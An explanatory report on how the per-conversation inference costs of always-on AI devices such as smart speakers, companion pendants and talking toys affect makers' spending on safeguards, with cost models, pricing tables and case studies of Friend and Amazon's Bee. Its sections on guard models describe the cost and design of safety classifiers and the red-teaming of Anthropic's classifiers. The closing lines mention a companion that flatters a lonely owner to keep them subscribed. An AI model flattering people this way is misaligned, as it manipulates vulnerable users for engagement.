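# How the cost of running AI affects safety in always-on consumer devices

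## What are always-on AI devices, and why does each conversation cost their makers money?

An always-on AI device is a consumer product that listens or watches continuously, or stands ready to, and answers through an AI model. Smart speakers are the most familiar example. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, says more than 600 million devices run the Alexa assistant. In most always-on products, the hardware in the home amounts to a microphone, a loudspeaker and a connection, while the AI model runs on servers elsewhere. The device maker pays for those servers each time the owner speaks, but the owner has often paid only once, at the shop, or pays a flat fee. An owner who talks to the device more therefore costs the maker more and may not bring in any more money. This raises the suspicion that makers save money on the models and checks that keep the answers safe.

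The products on sale in late 2026 vary widely. Friend is a companion pendant that answered only by text message until it gained a speaker in July, according to PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026). Bee Frontier, a wristband that Amazon (2026) announced in October, turns the conversations around its wearer into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. Google's newest smart speaker, introduced in June, uses the company's Gemini models to answer questions and control lights and appliances (Chen and Alexander, *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*, 2026). The Chinese firm UBTech designed its humanoid companion robot, the Uworld U1, to learn a household's routines and hold natural conversations, as Mehrotra reported in *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (2026). A talking toy puts the same parts inside a plush animal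 or a doll and answers a child. AI robot pets, a similar product, are now common enough for TechRadar's *Forget getting a puppy for Christmas* to pick out nine as gifts. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* adds bag charms and digital work badges to the list.

"Always-on" devices differ in when they start costing their makers money. A kitchen speaker is on all day but does very little until someone says its name, so its maker starts paying when a person addresses it. The maker of the Bee Frontier wristband starts paying when anybody nearby talks. The wristband has a microphone button and a light that shows when it is on, and the wearer can set it to switch itself off after, say, five or fifteen minutes of silence.

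### From the microphone to the answer

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a smart speaker whether the dog can have some grapes. (It can't; grapes can poison dogs.) Several pieces of software handle the question before a reply comes out of the loudspeaker, and several companies may collect money along the way. In a typical arrangement the work and the bills fall like this:

| Step | Where it usually runs | Whom the device maker pays |
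|---|---|---|
| Listening for a wake word | The device | Nobody, after buying the chip |
| Carrying the audio | Home internet, or the owner's phone for a wearable | Nobody; the owner pays for the connection |
| Speech recognition | Servers, occasionally the device or phone | A speech-to-text company, or its own cloud |
| Assembling the context | The device maker's servers | Whoever hosts those servers |
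| Language model | The model provider's servers | The model provider |
| Guard model, if there is one | Servers, before or after the language model | The model provider or the host |
| Speech synthesis | Servers | A text-to-speech company, or its own cloud |

The wake word is a name such as "Alexa" that signals the start of a request. According to Amazon's (2023) white paper on Alexa's privacy, a program on each Echo speaker compares the sounds in the room with the word's acoustic pattern, holding only a short stretch of audio in temporary memory and continuously overwriting it. When the program finds a match, the speaker begins streaming audio to Amazon's servers. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a more powerful program there checks the audio again and ends the stream if the first match was a mistake, such as a voice on the radio saying "Alexa". Even a mistaken match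 therefore uses a little server time. Amazon also has a Follow Up Mode, which lets the owner carry on without repeating the wake word. Amazon switches this mode on for compatible Echo devices when their owner joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant.

Many wearables don't require a wake word. Omi, which makes AI wearables and publishes its code, documents in unusual detail how its system handles audio. The wearable streams audio over Bluetooth to a phone app, which forwards it to Omi's servers. The servers send it to a speech-to-text provider, which returns a transcript while the wearer is still talking. After a long enough silence, the servers close the conversation. An earlier version of Omi's documentation lists the provider as Deepgram, an outside company, so under that arrangement another firm processed the audio of every conversation that reached the servers.

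Speech recognition can also run on the owner's phone. Omi's app offers this option, which spares the maker from paying for transcription. Amazon has made a small change in the other direction. Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, reported that from March 2025 Alexa devices would send all their recordings to the cloud. Only three Echo models had ever been able to transcribe speech themselves, and those still sent the text to Amazon's servers for an answer, according to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*.

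Once the grape question is in text form, the device maker's software assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. A language model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so each time the software has to supply the maker's standing instructions (what the assistant is for, how it should talk, which subjects need caution), the recent turns of the conversation, and any stored facts about the household that seem relevant. Amazon says Alexa can draw on notes, calendars, emails and past conversations, and can remember details such as a liking for Thai food. The "short-term memory" that Chen and Alexander describe in Google's speaker is this kind of conversational context.

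The language model then produces an answer. The model provider, which owns the model, may be the device maker itself, as with Google, or another firm, and some products use models from both. Alexa+ routes each request to whichever model suits it, and Amazon says the options include its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Price is one of the things Amazon considers. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Amazon's Alexa chief responded to a question about how much of Alexa+ was Claude by saying that the company starts with its own technology, and praised Nova's speed, accuracy and "unbelievable price performance".

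A guard model is a separate, usually small, model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one. It might flag a question about self-harm before the main model sees it, or block a reply that tells a child where to find matches. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, says the maker can run policy checks on the transcript before the main model responds, and generate speech only once the system has an approved answer. Both steps are optional. Checking the reply also adds a delay, because the speaker stays silent while the guard model processes it, and people notice pauses in conversation. Finally, a text-to-speech model turns the approved words into a voice.

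Some devices replace most of this chain with a single model that takes in sound and puts out sound. The newest of these models listen and speak at the same time, which can make a conversation feel more like talking to a person. But OpenAI recommends the chain to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, and LiveKit, which makes software for voice systems, calls it the right default for most products. The chain also makes it easy to replace one model without changing the others. AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech models, advertises that a developer can "swap the LLM [large language model] without touching transcription". The voice can stay the same too, so a company could switch a toy bear to a cheaper language model overnight and its owner would still hear the same voice.

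For wearables, processing continues after a conversation ends. Omi's servers give the conversation a title, summary and category, then extract tasks, events and "memories", which are lasting facts about the wearer. The maker pays for these several rounds of processing even if the wearer only sat in meetings all day and never asked the device a question.

### Why one more question is not free

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. A device's inference cost is what its maker pays for models to process the owner's speech, images and text. Training is a separate cost, which the model provider bears before the device ships. Inference is expensive by the standards of software because, for each piece of text it writes, a large language model does arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, using specialised chips that are costly to buy and run. Larger models generally need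 more arithmetic per answer.

Providers measure and price the work in tokens. A token is a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word, so "Can the dog have some grapes?" comes to about eight. They count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and the reading is where costs can creep up. Take a companion device with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and suppose that each question and answer together add 100 tokens to the conversation. At the first question the model reads the instructions and the question. At the twentieth it reads the instructions, 1,900 tokens of earlier talk and the new question. In general, with instructions of length I, exchanges of length e and n turns, the reading comes to

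nI + e × n(n − 1)/2

tokens, plus the new questions themselves. For twenty turns that is about 39,000 tokens, although the owner and the device have exchanged only 2,000. The conversation grows in proportion to the number of turns and the rereading grows with its square.

Makers can reduce the cost of each conversation. Providers commonly charge less for text that they have just processed, and a maker can summarise the older turns or drop them. Dropping them saves money but may make the device less safe, because the lost text may include a sentence that would have changed the answer, such as the owner mentioning an allergy or saying that life was not worth living.

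Older products cost their makers little or nothing per use. A doll with twelve recorded phrases costs its maker nothing extra when a child presses its stomach, and a word processor runs on the customer's computer and electricity. Economists call the cost of serving one more use the marginal cost, and for ordinary software it is close to zero. Even a website that answers from a server usually costs its owner only a tiny fraction of a cent per visit. Software companies have therefore been happy to sell unlimited use for a flat fee, and they usually want customers to use the product as much as possible.

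The more people use an always-on device, the more it costs its maker to run. According to Sacra's investor note, *Friend pendant unsustainable business model*, the original Friend pendant's most engaged users were also its most expensive, and they had paid only once. The relaunched version charges a monthly fee to keep memories beyond 30 days. Small costs also add up for makers with many more devices. Across 600 million devices, one extra cent per device each month comes to $6 million a month.

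### Two kinds of safety spending

A safeguard is anything that makes harmful answers less likely, including model training, instructions, filters, testing and human review. Safety spending is what a device maker pays for safeguards, and some of it recurs with every conversation. If the maker uses a more expensive model because it handles delicate questions better, the maker pays the difference on every answer. A guard model that checks either the question or the reply adds a second round of inference, and checking both adds a third. Longer instructions also cost more because the model processes them at every turn. In the twenty-turn conversation above, 300 tokens of rules about medicines, strangers and self-harm add 6,000 tokens.

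The remaining costs are fixed and do not depend on how much owners talk. They include testing before launch, specialists in child development or mental health, staff to handle incidents, and software updates over the life of the product. For testing, OpenAI's guide advises developers to start with single requests in synthetic speech, then use recordings of real people, and then have a simulated caller hold long conversations with interruptions and changes of mind, repeating the scenarios to compare results. The guide is written for tasks like booking appointments, but a toy maker could use the same method to find out what its bear tells a child who has found some pills.

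Amazon has people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to correct misunderstandings and judge whether answers were accurate and appropriate. The cost of human review rises with use if a company reviews a constant share of conversations, but not if it reviews a constant number.

The distinction matters because the price of inference directly affects only part of safety spending. A maker that drops its guard model saves money on every conversation, while one that skips testing saves a fixed amount however much people use the device. Inference costs may still lead a maker to skip testing, but they do so by straining its whole budget. Testing also costs less per device for companies that sell more. A hypothetical $300,000 testing programme costs $30 a toy for a company that sells 10,000 and 30 cents a toy for one that sells a million. The two kinds of spending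 also interact, because a maker that switches to a cheaper model ought to repeat its tests, which reduces the saving. If it skips them, it saves on both the model and the testing.

### The claim about cost and safety

The claim is that inference cost pushes device makers to use cheaper models, cap usage, or count on owners losing interest. A maker could do any or all of these. If this is right, makers that own their models should generally feel less pressure than makers that buy from a provider at full price, and the pressure should ease as inference gets cheaper. A device could instead be unsafe because its maker never thought to test it, or because its maker bought the best model available and gave it careless instructions.

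The most obvious way to save money is to use a cheaper model. A smaller model may miss a warning sign that a larger one would catch, or follow its instructions less reliably late in a long conversation. It may also answer faster, and if it is small enough to run on the device or the phone, the owner's speech can stay in the house. The savings could pay for a guard model, which might make the cheaper system the safer one overall.

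A usage cap limits messages, minutes, memory or model quality within a period. A cap helps a parent who wants a toy to go quiet after half an hour, and it may help a lonely adult who talks to a pendant all evening. But it could also cut off someone who has just said they are in danger, or move them to a weaker model mid-conversation. If a memory cap deletes data after a month, the device stores less of its owner's private information, but it also loses what they said about their health.

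Dependence on abandonment is the least visible of the three. Abandonment means that an owner stops using a device, whether or not they keep paying for it. An owner who pays a subscription for a pendant in a drawer costs almost nothing to serve. Accountants use the term "breakage" for income from things that customers pay for but never use. A maker that counts on breakage has little reason to improve a product that people are abandoning, including its safeguards. But it also has little reason to make the product hard to stop using, which could protect users if the product is a companion for lonely people or small children.

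## What does it cost to run one device, and how much of that is safety?

A device maker's inference bill is usually private, but model providers publish their prices, so an outsider can estimate it. A talking device uses four things that providers charge for, and its monthly cost is

C = M × a + R × b + W × c + S × d

where M is the minutes of speech to transcribe, R the tokens the language model reads, W the tokens it writes and S the minutes of speech to synthesise. The letters a, b, c and d stand for their prices.

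The formula leaves out the maker's own servers and any tools the model calls. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, so one search costs a cent, as much as several long conversations with its smallest model.

### Prices in late 2026

The prices below are list prices in dollars, from OpenAI on 27 September and 21 November and from Google on 11 October.

| What the maker buys | Price | Product and date |
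|---|---|---|
| Top model | $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 21 November |
| Mid-priced model | $2 read, $10 written | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 21 November |
| Small model | $0.10 read, $0.50 written | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 27 September |
| Transcription of finished recordings | $0.0045 a minute | OpenAI, 27 September |
| Live transcription | $0.017 a minute | OpenAI, 21 November |
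| Synthesised speech | $0.009 a minute | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, 11 October |

The top model costs 80 times as much as the small one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the top model, $8 and $40, but Google Cloud lists a rival, Gemini 4 Carbon, at half those prices from 1 December. Small models make commercial sense for talking devices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the previous Luna as a model for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads", and running a talking plush bear is that kind of work.

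Large customers can negotiate discounts, and a maker that owns its models pays for chips and electricity instead of list prices. The estimates that follow therefore fit a small company better than they fit Amazon or Google.

### One device, three owners

The example here is a companion speaker that waits for a wake word and uses the chain of separate models. Its instructions are 1,000 tokens long. Each question lasts 10 seconds (30 tokens) and each answer lasts 24 seconds (70 tokens). These token counts are in line with the 175 tokens per spoken minute that Google assumes in its estimates. The device has no camera, stored memories or guard model, and the language model answers without hidden reasoning. The example assumes a 30-day month.

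In a conversation of twenty turns, the maker transcribes 3⅓ minutes of speech for 1.5 cents and synthesises 8 minutes for 7.2 cents. The language model reads 39,600 tokens and writes 1,400. That costs about half a cent with the small model and 37 cents with the top one. Over a month, for owners with different habits, the bill looks like this:

| Owner | Daily use | Transcription | Synthesised speech | Small model | or top model |
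|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | One conversation of 5 turns (3 minutes) | $0.11 | $0.54 | $0.02 | $1.90 |
| Middling | One conversation of 20 turns (11 minutes) | $0.45 | $2.16 | $0.14 | $11.18 |
| Heavy | Three conversations of 60 turns (1 hour 42 minutes in all) | $4.05 | $19.44 | $2.34 | $187.06 |

With the small model, the middling owner costs $2.75 a month, 95% of it for speech. A maker that has already chosen the small model can save little more on the language model, so it will probably cut costs next by switching to a cheaper voice. With the top model, the same owner costs $13.79 a month, most of it for the language model. The heavy owner costs about $26 a month with the small model and $211 with the top one.

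Google will double its price for synthesised speech on 1 January 2027, which would add $2.16 to the bill of an owner with moderate use. That increase is about fifteen times what the small language model costs.

A single model that both takes in and produces audio costs even more. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for active GPT-Live voice sessions and 2 cents a minute for sessions on standby. It charges separately for any other model working behind the voice. The typical owner's 340 minutes would cost $17. A session left on standby day and night would cost $864 a month, so the device maker has to close each session when the conversation ends.

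### A device that transcribes all day

A wearable that streams all 16 of its owner's waking hours to a live transcription service would send 28,800 minutes of audio a month. That would cost about $490 at OpenAI's price, or $259 at Google's estimate of 0.9 cents a minute. Hardly any buyer would pay that, so the maker has to send less audio or transcribe it more cheaply.

Suppose instead that the device detects speech, sends only the four hours a day when somebody is talking, and waits for each recording to finish. Transcription then costs $32.40 a month. The language model reads each day's transcript three times, to write a summary, a task list and a set of memories, and writes 2,000 tokens each time. This costs 47 cents a month with the small model and about $37 with the top model. The total with the small model is roughly $33 a month, even if the wearer never asks the device a question.

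Transcribing on the owner's phone, as Omi's app allows, would leave only the 47 cents. It can also protect privacy, since the recordings can stay on the phone. A timer that switches the microphone off after a silence, like the Bee Frontier's, also saves money if the maker would otherwise pay to transcribe the silence.

### Why long conversations cost so much more

The heavy owner takes nine times as many turns as the middling owner, but costs almost seventeen times as much in top-model fees, because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the model rereads about k × n²/2 tokens over n turns, so a conversation twice as long needs about four times as much rereading. At 100 tokens per turn, the model rereads 19,000 tokens over twenty turns, 177,000 over sixty and 1.99 million over two hundred. The two-hundred-turn conversation lasts under two hours,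 and its rereading costs almost $16 at the top model's full price.

Caching removes most of this cost, because providers charge less to reread text they have just processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, a quarter more than the normal price. Each rereading then costs 40 cents per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists similar terms, under which storing text for five minutes pays for itself after one rereading.

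Caching reduces the top model's cost for the twenty-turn conversation from 37 cents to 10. The monthly totals, including speech, become:

| Owner | Small model | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.66 | $1.56 |
| Middling | $2.65 | $5.61 |
| Heavy | $23.97 | $53.19 |

Even with caching, the cost of rereading earlier talk grows with the square of the conversation's length. With the top model, it overtakes all the device's other costs combined after about 430 turns, or four hours of talk, compared with about 40 turns without caching.

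Caching also weakens the financial case for dropping earlier parts of a conversation. The discount applies only to an unbroken run of text from the beginning, so a maker that drops the oldest turn each time has to pay full price for everything after the gap. At the sixtieth turn, rereading all 5,900 tokens of earlier talk from the cache costs about a quarter of a cent, compared with a cent and a half for reading only the latest 1,900 tokens afresh. A maker can avoid this by dropping old turns in occasional large blocks, but the saving within a single conversation is small, so keeping an owner's early mention of an allergy or of despair in the context costs very little.

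The discount expires, so if the owner resumes a conversation after an hour, the provider may have to process the whole conversation again at full price. For the example device, this costs a few cents at most.

### What safeguards add to the bill

The table shows how many extra dollars per month safeguards add to the cost of running the device, with caching for the main model. The first safeguard is 300 more tokens of instructions about medicines, strangers and self-harm, sent at every turn. The next is a guard model, at GPT-6 Luna's price, that checks every question and every reply. It has 500 tokens of its own instructions, reads the whole conversation each time, writes a five-token verdict and gets no caching discount. The last two rows replace the small main model with a more expensive one.

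| Safeguard | Light owner | Middling owner | Heavy owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions, small main model | under $0.01 | under $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Safety instructions, top main model | $0.10 | $0.16 | $0.91 |
| Guard model on questions and replies | $0.02 | $0.18 | $3.82 |
| Mid-priced main model instead of small | $0.21 | $0.71 | $6.95 |
| Top main model instead of small | $0.89 | $2.96 | $29.23 |

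Safety instructions cost so little that expense is a poor reason to leave them out. With a small main model, the guard model and the instructions together add about 4% to the bill for light use, 7% for moderate use and 16% for heavy use. The increase is larger for heavy use because the guard also rereads long conversations. Caching would reduce this cost. Showing the guard only the latest few turns would also reduce it, but the guard might then miss a danger that builds up slowly.

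The cost of the guard depends on which model does the checking. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest current model in Anthropic's October price list, costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, ten times as much as Luna. With Haiku as the guard, the middling owner's guard cost rises from 18 cents to $1.85, a large addition to a bill of $2.65.

Replacing the main model with a more expensive one costs far more than adding the cheap guard. That extra cost may not all be safety spending, because the more expensive model may not be safer and the device maker may want it for better conversation anyway.

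### Measured overheads

These are estimates for an imaginary device, but Anthropic has published a figure for a real guard. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that check what goes into and comes out of Claude, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They were trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts the extra computing cost at 23.7%. The researchers estimated this by averaging the lengths of 1,000 random exchanges from real use of Claude.ai and calculating what each classifier would cost to run at those average lengths.

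*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this overhead and the number of wrongly refused requests had limited how practical the earlier system was to deploy. The researchers first built a classifier that read questions and replies together, which was more accurate but used about 50% more compute than the old pair. They then put a model about a third the size in front of it to check every exchange and pass about 10% on to the larger one. With more efficient software and newer models, this arrangement used 5.4 times less compute than the large classifier alone.

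The final version costs even less to run. Its first check is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, and Cunningham and colleagues found the system more robust than any other they tested.

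A toy company can't simply copy this. The probe needs access to the main model's internals, which a company that buys answers from a provider doesn't have. The company would have to rely on the provider's own guard or run a model whose weights are public. The Anthropic guards detect content about weapons, so a guard for a child's toy bear would also need different rules and training examples.

The percentages don't apply to cheap devices either, because they compare the guard's cost with that of the model it protects. A guard that adds 1% to the cost of running a large model could cost more than running a small model. On the example device without caching, the guard costs more than the small main model because it reads everything twice. The guard is still a modest share of the total bill because the voice costs so much.

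*Exstill* (2026), a review of how the large providers screen their traffic, notes that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower safety model will assess. It concludes that nearly every such design choice saves time or computing but loses something elsewhere. For example, classifiers that pass along too little can miss something the safety model would have caught. The measured overheads show that a well-designed guard can be inexpensive to run, but they don't include what Anthropic spent designing it.

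### Testing costs, large makers and small ones

The fixed cost of testing a safety system can be large. In 2025, Anthropic published classifiers whose prototype 183 people had tried to defeat, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. At an assumed $50 an hour, that work would cost at least $150,000, not counting analysis of the results. Anthropic later paid $55,000 in prizes for a public test.

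A $300,000 testing programme like the one in the earlier example costs $60 per device when spread across 5,000 devices, enough to run the middling owner's guard model for 27 years. Spread across 5 million devices, it costs 6 cents per device, enough to run the guard model for about ten days.

The order of expense reverses if we look at the maker's total spending. If every owner is a middling one, the guard costs the small company about $11,000 a year, and moving from the small main model to the top one costs about $177,000. Testing, at $300,000, is its largest safety expense, at least in the first year. For the company with 5 million devices, the guard costs $11 million a year and the better model $177 million, so the $300,000 for testing is small by comparison. A large maker that skips testing therefore can't plausibly blame the cost. A small maker might, but its testing expense has little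 to do with the price of inference.

A company should also repeat its tests each time it changes a device's model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied model versions sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, and found that AI developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months. A companion robot that lasts five years would therefore need at least three model changes. The small company would have to pay for each new round of tests from the sale of the same 5,000 robots or from its subscriptions.

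### Is the cost of running a device falling?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. A study by Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and 9-fold to 900-fold a year for other milestones. Epoch AI's more recent *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests a slower fall, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and warns that the earlier study did not account for models that write long reasoning before they answer.

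*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) also estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, based on the number of tokens each model used on a test multiplied by their price. This measure is more useful to a device maker than the price per token, because the maker pays for every token used. But the rate depended heavily on the level of ability. On a test of advanced science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The cost of running a toy that needs a fairly modest model may therefore fall more slowly than the headline figures.

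The newest data, which run to October 2026, point to a slower fall. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of inference, adjusted for quality, falls by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Buyers' average price per token falls by only 17%, because many of them move to better models. Prices of existing versions rarely change, and rise about as often as they fall. A device maker therefore has to switch models to benefit, and a careful one has to test the replacement. OpenRouter's customers mostly write software, so device makers may behave differently.

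List prices have moved in both directions. The median price of reading a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). In July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model by about 80% but left its top model's price alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By late September, the price of reading a million tokens had fallen from 20 cents to 10 with the company's next small model. But Google Cloud doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, when a launch promotion ended. A maker that bases its subscription price on a promotion could be losing money a few months later.

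Meanwhile, devices are using more tokens. Many newer models reason in text that the owner never hears, and providers charge for it as output. If the example device writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the middling owner's monthly bill rises by $12 with the top model and 15 cents with the small one. Reading 5,000 tokens of stored memories at every turn adds $2.64 with the top model and 5 cents with the small one, even with caching. If the device also speaks unprompted ten times a day, reading its instructions and memories afresh each time, the bill rises by another $15 or 19 cents, plus about a dollar for the voice.

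Together these features raise the language-model cost about tenfold, from $3 to $33 with the top model and from 4 cents to 43 cents with the small one. At the rates that Epoch AI, Gundlach and Zhang estimate, falling prices would offset this increase in one to two years.

A camera adds to the cost. Suppose a pendant takes one picture a minute through the waking day, and each picture uses 560 tokens, the figure Google gives for one of its models. Processing the pictures would cost $4.84 a month with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 30 cents per million tokens, and $129 a month with the top model, at $8 per million.

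Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider market. A fixed level of performance became cheaper, but the cost of running the best models of the day on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

The cost of running a device is therefore falling if the device stays the same and its maker keeps moving to cheaper models. It may well be rising if the maker always wants the best model and adds memory, reasoning and a camera. For the simplest devices, the fall is nearly over. Even if the small language model became free, the middling owner's bill would drop only from $2.65 to $2.61, because the maker would still have to pay for the voice.

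## How does the way a device is paid for change what its maker wants?

With caching, the example companion speaker costs its maker about 47 cents per hour of conversation if it uses the small language model, and roughly a dollar if it uses the top one. The hourly cost is nearly the same for light and heavy users, but the maker's earnings from another hour depend on how the owner pays.

Let D be what the maker keeps from the price of the device after making and selling it. Let v be the inference cost of an hour of conversation, h the hours an owner talks each month, and T the number of months of use. The maker's profit from one owner, before fixed costs such as testing, is:

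| Plan | Profit per owner | What another hour does to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single purchase | D − vhT | Reduces it by v |
| Flat fee of F a month | D + (F − vh)T | Reduces it by v, unless talking more keeps the owner subscribed |
| Payment by use, at p an hour | D + (p − v)hT | Adds p − v |
| Subsidy from other sales, worth B a month | D + (B − vh)T | Reduces it by v, unless the hour leads to more sales |

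Suppose the single-purchase maker keeps $70 from each sale, and the other makers sell the device at cost. The flat fee is $10 a month, the price by use is $1 an hour, and the subsidised device brings in $5 a month of profit from other products. Over two years with the small model, the three owners from the earlier example are worth:

| Plan | Light owner | Middling owner | Heavy owner |
|---|---|---|---|
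| Single purchase | $54 | $6 | −$505 |
| Flat fee | $224 | $176 | −$335 |
| Payment by use | $18 | $72 | $649 |
| Subsidy | $104 | $56 | −$455 |

The amounts depend on the assumed prices, and the heavy user would surely talk less if charged a dollar an hour. But under every plan except pay-per-use, the maker earns less from owners who talk more.

The payment plan also affects which safeguards a maker can easily afford. The guard model in the earlier example costs 18 cents a month for an owner with moderate use, or $4.32 over two years. That is two-thirds of the profit of a maker that is paid only once, at purchase. A maker that charges a flat fee recovers this cost if the guard keeps the owner subscribed for about 18 days longer. A maker that charges by use can cover it by adding three cents to the hourly price.

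Moving from the small main model to the top one costs $71 over the same period. A maker that sells the device for a single payment would then lose money on the middling owner. A maker that charges a flat fee would have to keep that owner for another 16 months to make up the difference.

Some safeguards shorten conversations. For example, a companion device might suggest after two hours that a lonely owner ring a friend or go to bed. Shorter conversations save money for a maker that sold the device outright or charges a flat fee, but reduce the income of one that charges by the hour. A maker paid a fixed amount can therefore have a financial reason to limit long conversations, and also to use a weaker model in short ones.

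### Friend and the single purchase

Friend's pendant was at first a one-time purchase. In 2024 the company planned to sell it for $99 with no subscription, GeekWire reported. By the time it shipped in 2025, the price was $129, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249*. Sacra's *Friend*, a profile for investors, notes that the price included unlimited use of the AI model.

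The company's founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the ‘friend.com’ AI necklace ads with graffiti*, that the pendant cost him "an unfathomable amount of money if you actually use the product". He also said that the median user sent it 238 messages a day.

Friend has not published what it pays to run the pendant, but the prices in the previous section allow a rough estimate. The original pendant answered in text, so Friend did not have to pay to generate speech, but the device listened all the time. At the earlier figure of $32.40 a month for transcribing four hours of speech a day, transcription would use up the $129 purchase price in four months, even if the pendant had cost nothing to make.

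Even so, inference was probably not the company's largest expense. It had shipped about 1,000 pendants by October 2025, and transcription for all of them would have cost $32,400 a month at the same rate. Schiffmann told Roytburg he had spent $1 million on an advertising campaign, enough for about two and a half years of that transcription.

The July 2026 relaunch of Friend's AI pendant added a speaker and raised the price to $249. There is also a new fee of $9.99 a month for keeping memories beyond 30 days (Popa, 2026, *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*).

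Inference costs may have driven the change. Schiffmann's remark shows that he was thinking about them ten months earlier. But he had only floated subscriptions then, along with accessories and insurance, and Roytburg does not report him linking any of these to inference costs. He was also already planning the speaker, which he mentioned to CNN's Duffy (2025) in *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace*. Popa attributes the higher price to the speaker.

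Outsiders drew the direct link to cost. In *Friend Is an AI Wearable That Listens to You 24/7*, Xataka On guessed early on that a subscription might follow to cover computing, and Sacra inferred that the original plan might be unsustainable. Their reasoning is sound, and cost probably played some part, but nothing Schiffmann said in these interviews establishes that it did.

The new prices also match the costs only loosely. The monthly fee buys longer memory, so an owner who talks all day without subscribing pays no more than one who hardly talks. Reading stored memories with a small model costs little, about 5 cents a month in the earlier example. The fee may still work as a rough charge for heavy use, because the owners who most want a companion to remember them probably talk to it most.

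Even a subscriber's payments may not cover the cost of constant listening. The pendant and a year's subscription cost $369, while a year of transcription at four hours a day would cost $389 at OpenAI's list price. The speaker adds another running cost. Either Friend pays far less than list prices, or it needs many owners to wear the pendant for less than four hours a day.

According to the formula, a company that sells a device outright should want owners to talk less. Schiffmann seemed to want them to talk more. He was proud of the 238 messages, and he told Duffy that a companion that pushes back is more engaging than one that always agrees. A likely explanation is that investors were funding Friend, and a startup can show investors heavy use as a sign that people want the product. In that case, the loss on each engaged owner works like an advertising expense as long as the investors keep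 funding the company.

Friend spent some money on safety under the single-purchase plan. Schiffmann told Duffy that encryption had taken priority over many product features and that he had just paid professional hackers $30,000 to try to break into the system. That comes to about $6 for each of the roughly 5,000 pendants sold by early November 2025. The hackers tested whether an intruder could get at owners' data, not what the companion says to someone in distress.

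The company has since made a promise that could restrict how it saves money. *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) quotes its pledge that "No friend will receive an update intended to erase its identity". Switching to a cheaper language model would probably change how a companion talks, so an owner might see the switch as a breach. An owner might also object to an update that makes a companion safer by changing its character. In both cases, the company could argue that the update was not "intended to" erase the companion's identity.

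Friend has already changed its AI model supplier once. Xataka On described the first version as relying on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and Roytburg found that the pendant used Google's Gemini. Neither gives a reason for the change, and the company could have switched for price, speed or quality.

### Bee and the flat fee

Amazon's Bee wearables combine a cheap device with a monthly fee. The Frontier wristband costs $75, and the Eclipse, a card-shaped device that attaches magnetically to a phone, costs $100. The service costs around $12 a month, according to Dotson (2026), in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations*. A Frontier owner who stays for a year therefore pays about $219, about two-thirds of it in fees. The technology commentator Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, thought the device "pretty amazing", especially at "a mere $75", which is the price without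 the fee.

If Amazon paid OpenAI's list price to transcribe finished recordings and used a small model to write the summaries, $12 would cover nearly an hour and a half of speech a day. Amazon has its own models and servers, so it can probably afford more, but its costs still rise with every conversation while the fee stays the same.

But a flat-fee maker also has a reason to keep owners talking, since those who hardly use the device may cancel. Suppose the middling owner, who pays $10 a month for the example speaker, starts talking for one extra hour each month. Over two years, the extra hours cost the maker $11.28. Each additional month of subscription then brings in $6.88 after inference, so the maker comes out ahead if the habit keeps the owner for two months longer. This isn't true of the heavy owner, who costs the maker more than the fee every month. Among owners who use the device,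 the maker earns most from those who use it just enough to keep paying. It earns even more from people who pay without using it, as a later section examines.

A subscription gives the maker a reason to fix faults that would make people cancel, such as a toy that frightens a child. The maker has less reason to fix faults that owners don't notice or don't mind. For example, a companion that flatters a lonely person may keep that person subscribed for years.

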